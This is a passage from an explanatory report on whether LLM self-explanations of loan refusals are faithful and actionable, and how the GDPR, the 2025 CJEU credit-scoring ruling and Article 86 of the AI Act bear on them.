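They add the condition that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Suppose an LLM tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, when the real reason was her job. She might spend two years paying off the debts and then be refused again. A vaguer explanation would have done less harm, because she couldn't have acted on it. But even a faithful explanation can be useless to her if it is too technical or doesn't help with the decision she faces.

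Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest three uses for self-explanations:

- **Translation.** An LLM puts the results of other explanation methods into plain language for people without technical training.
- **Decision support.** An LLM presents arguments and leaves the decision to a person. For example, it might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and a doctor would choose between them.
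- **Deliberation.** Several LLMs present different points of view to people who are making a decision together.

The condition is essential for translation but matters less for the other two uses. A doctor can check whether a test result supports a diagnosis without knowing whether the result influenced the LLM, but a refused loan applicant can't make a similar check, because she needs to know what the lender's model will do with her next application.

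Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring actionability with experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations. Useful measures include accuracy, time, workload and how often people wrongly override good advice. The researchers also say experts and lay people should evaluate explanations separately, because technical language that impresses a patient may contain errors a doctor would spot.

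### The "logic involved" under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows them, for instance, if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

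*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes a long dispute over whether these provisions create a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions such a right only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not legally binding.

On 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

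A credit-scoring company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, says it must also let the person understand which of their personal data the company used.

The company doesn't have to publish its algorithm, according to CDBF's Swiss legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close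 to a counterfactual explanation.

The ruling therefore requires a mainly local explanation, although "procedure and principles" also covers some general information about the method. A chart of average feature importance would not be enough, because it wouldn't show the customer how the company used her data.

Legal experts expressed a similar preference in an earlier study by State and colleagues. Nine GDPR experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of refused loans. All nine saw a global SHAP chart, and each also saw two of three local explanations (SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a pair of rules). They preferred the local explanations and found the global chart uninformative about the customer's case. Whether the model had been right to refuse the loan made little difference to them.

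None of the explanations fully satisfied the experts. Several thought that ordinary customers wouldn't understand the SHAP charts and recommended plain text. One praised the counterfactuals for showing customers how to improve their chances, but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The letters about income and debt, which are true but incomplete, have the same weakness.

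### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask an organisation to explain a decision that it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal effects or significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions in which a person had the final say, which the GDPR's rules on purely automated decisions may not cover. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

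The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Its duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and its starting date is less clear. But it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk, so loan applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

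Article 86 also calls for a local explanation and an account of how the organisation used the system. A lender whose staff always follow the LLM's recommendation would have to describe a different procedure from a lender whose staff treat it as one opinion among several. The LLM can't provide this account by explaining its answer, because it has no information about what the staff did with that answer.

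### Whether a self-explanation could satisfy the law

Neither law prescribes a technique, so a lender could use an LLM to write the explanation. But the Dun & Bradstreet ruling was about a credit score, and its consequences for self-explanations are open to interpretation. The most natural reading of "actually applied" is that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible letter that misstates why the LLM refused the loan would not be enough.

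A counterfactual that the lender has checked by rerunning the model would be a better candidate, because it would give the applicant a tested statement of the kind the court suggested. It still might not show all the personal data the LLM used, since it could leave out other details that influenced the decision. The lender could look for these by changing or removing other details.

Even a complete explanation of one refusal may not prove discrimination. The applicant would need to know how the lender treated other people, and these rights don't give her access to their files. The lender, or a regulator with access to its records, would have to test the model on many applications and report the pattern.
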